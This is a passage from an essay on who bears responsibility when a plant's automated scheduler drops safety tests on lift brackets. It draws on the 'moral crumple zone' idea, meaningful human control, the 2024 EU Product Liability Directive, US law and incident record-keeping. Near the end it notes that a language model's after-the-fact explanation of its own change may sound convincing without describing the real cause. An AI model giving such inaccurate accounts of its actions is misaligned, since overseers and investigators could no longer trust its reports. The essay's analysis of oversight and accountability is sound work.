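During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water. They couldn't read the water level in the steam generator directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Early headlines blamed human error. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's own automatic braking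 was off while Uber's software was driving.

The remote operator in the plant is in a similar position. The night's log has the operator's name beside the change, ten minutes after the truck left, but no entry for the engineer who switched on the setting, so an investigator who starts from that log will find the operator first.

Sometimes a rule assigns responsibility to one person in advance. Elish cites the US regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, even if the autopilot flies most of the route. The same regulation also gives the pilot final authority, but the plant's operator can only stop the robots and has no say over the test plan.

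Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. A plant could learn from this case and finish its inquiry before naming anyone.

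Elish examined a few famous accidents and how Americans perceived them, not legal liability, so the cases can't show how often blame is misplaced. Operators can also deserve some of the blame. If the screen had shown "lift brake, sample only" at 21:51 and the operator had read it and done nothing, the term "crumple zone" would understate the operator's responsibility.

### What meaningful control would require

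Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person's presence "in the loop" is not enough for control. That person may lack information or options, or may do no more than press a button when a light comes on. They developed their account for autonomous weapons and extend it to civilian machines such as self-driving cars. It has two necessary conditions:

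- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can always trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understood the system and its moral significance.

The scheduler fails the tracking condition. Nobody at the plant would knowingly put lift passengers at risk to get a carmaker its brackets sooner, but the scheduler's formula contains only lateness and weights. A fixed rule that no lift bracket leaves without a full test would solve this. A higher weight on the lift order would not, because the scheduler could still give up a full test if that saved enough hours.

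The plant also fails the tracing condition. The engineer understood the setting but didn't know about the lift brackets, and the sales staff who won the lift order had never heard of the setting. The remedy is to have a named person review the scheduler's permissions before the plant accepts a new kind of product.

The account is more useful for finding such faults in advance than for dividing responsibility afterwards. It doesn't settle whose reasons count when they conflict, and the manager had a good reason for wanting the carmaker's order early. Its two conditions are also necessary but not sufficient for meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability require only a causal contribution, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The operator had little of any of these, so a prosecution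 would be unfair and would probably fail.

### The passenger's claim in Europe

The passenger can win compensation without finding out who or what shortened the test, because the cracked bracket is itself a defective product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not at fault. The plant would be liable as the maker of the bracket, and the lift maker as the maker of the lift. The passenger could claim the whole sum from either.

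The passenger could also sue the software maker. The directive treats software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, as a product. A plant that writes its own scheduler counts as a manufacturer too. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Whether this scheduler was defective is harder to say. Its maker would argue that the plant chose the setting, the passenger's lawyer would answer that software that cuts safety tests without asking is badly designed, and a court might accept either argument.

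If the court found the software defective, mistakes by the manager or the operator would not reduce what its maker owed the passenger, although the maker might recover part of the money from the plant under national law. Under the directive's recitals, a machine user's lack of concentration is foreseeable, and warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. If the operator saw the change late because the connection had failed, that might not excuse the maker either, because a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can be defective.

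The recitals also contradict Matthias's reason for excusing the maker of a learning machine. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not by what the manufacturer knew.

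The passenger must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Several rules make this easier:

- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. This includes software that lacks a logging function the law requires.
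- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the passenger need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The passenger doesn't have to explain how an AI system works.

The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

The directive applies to products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A lift bracket sold in 2027 is therefore covered, while a scheduler bought in 2024 stays under the 1985 directive, which left the status of software uncertain. If an update or continuous learning substantially modifies the scheduler, the new rules can apply to it from that moment.

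Member states have to write the directive into their own law. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not introduced a bill in parliament five days before the deadline. A passenger injured in Austria may face a dispute about which rules the court can use.

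The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act doesn't give an injured passenger a right to compensation.

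### Lost money and injured workers

The lift maker, whose assembly line stood still for a day without the other 60 brackets, cannot claim compensation under the new directive. The directive gives natural persons a right to compensation for injury and for certain damage to property and data, but not for purely financial loss or damage to property used only for work. It leaves contract claims to national law.

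A plant that misses an agreed delivery date is normally in breach of contract, whether a planner or a program rearranged the work. Contracts often excuse delays caused by events outside the plant's control, such as a flood, but the plant gave its scheduler the power to choose which customer would wait. The plant might not be liable if the urgent order were government-rated and the law protected the plant for obeying it. The damages depend on the contract, which may cap them or fix an amount for each day of delay. The plant could try to recover the money from the software maker, but their contract probably has a cap too.

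Suppose instead that the bracket breaks inside the plant and injures a technician. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and the workers' own duties don't remove that responsibility. So an owner can't meet it just by writing in a job description that the remote operator checks every change, especially when there are 70 changes a night. Where the AI Act's oversight duties apply, evidence that the overseer was poorly trained or overloaded could also count against the employer.

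### How American law differs

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The manufacturer of a cracked bracket would probably be liable without fault there too, but whether software counts as a product is less settled. Courts have often treated it as a service or as information, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead. In many states, a claimant who challenges a design must show that a safer one was feasible.

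American claimants don't have the directive's presumptions, but they have broad powers to demand documents and question witnesses under oath before a trial, so a determined lawyer may learn just as much about the scheduler. Many states divide damages according to fault, which would let the software maker reduce its share by arguing that the plant was also at fault. An injured technician would normally receive workers' compensation and could not sue the employer for negligence. The technician could still sue the software maker, which gives the technician's lawyer a strong reason to examine the scheduler.

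### The records that make an answer possible

After a failure, people expect an account of what happened, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that giving one becomes harder as systems grow more complex. The plant can make it easier by recording each reallocation as it happens.

| Question | What to record | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the priority? | The login, the time and the exact instruction | The manager, at 21:50, "urgent" |
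| Under what authority? | The person's role, the scheduler's limits and who set them | The manager could reorder jobs, and an engineer had allowed sampling |
| What did the system displace? | The old and new plan for every affected job and test | 36 tests dropped, 60 brackets a day late |
| What did the operator see, and when? | What the screen showed, when it appeared and when the operator opened it | An order number and "sample", listed at 21:51 and opened at 22:50 |
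| When did the change become final? | The last moment at which someone could reverse each step | 22:40, when the truck left |

Plants are most likely to neglect the row on authority. Software automatically records every click an operator makes, while a decision about settings may survive only in an old email. If a plant keeps detailed records of its operators and none of its engineers, the operators become a moral crumple zone, meaning they take the blame for failures they had little control over.

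The record should also contain what the operator's screen displayed, not just the message the scheduler sent, because the two can differ when a link is slow. If a language model made the change, the plant should keep the instructions and data the model received and the commands it issued. An explanation the model writes afterwards may sound convincing without describing the real cause.

A plant that keeps few records to limit what a court can order it to disclose would struggle to rebut a presumption against it, or to prove to the software maker that the fault lay in the scheduler. Under the new directive, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A plant that deletes its records after five years could face a claim over the lift bracket in the ninth year with no record of who allowed the sample test.
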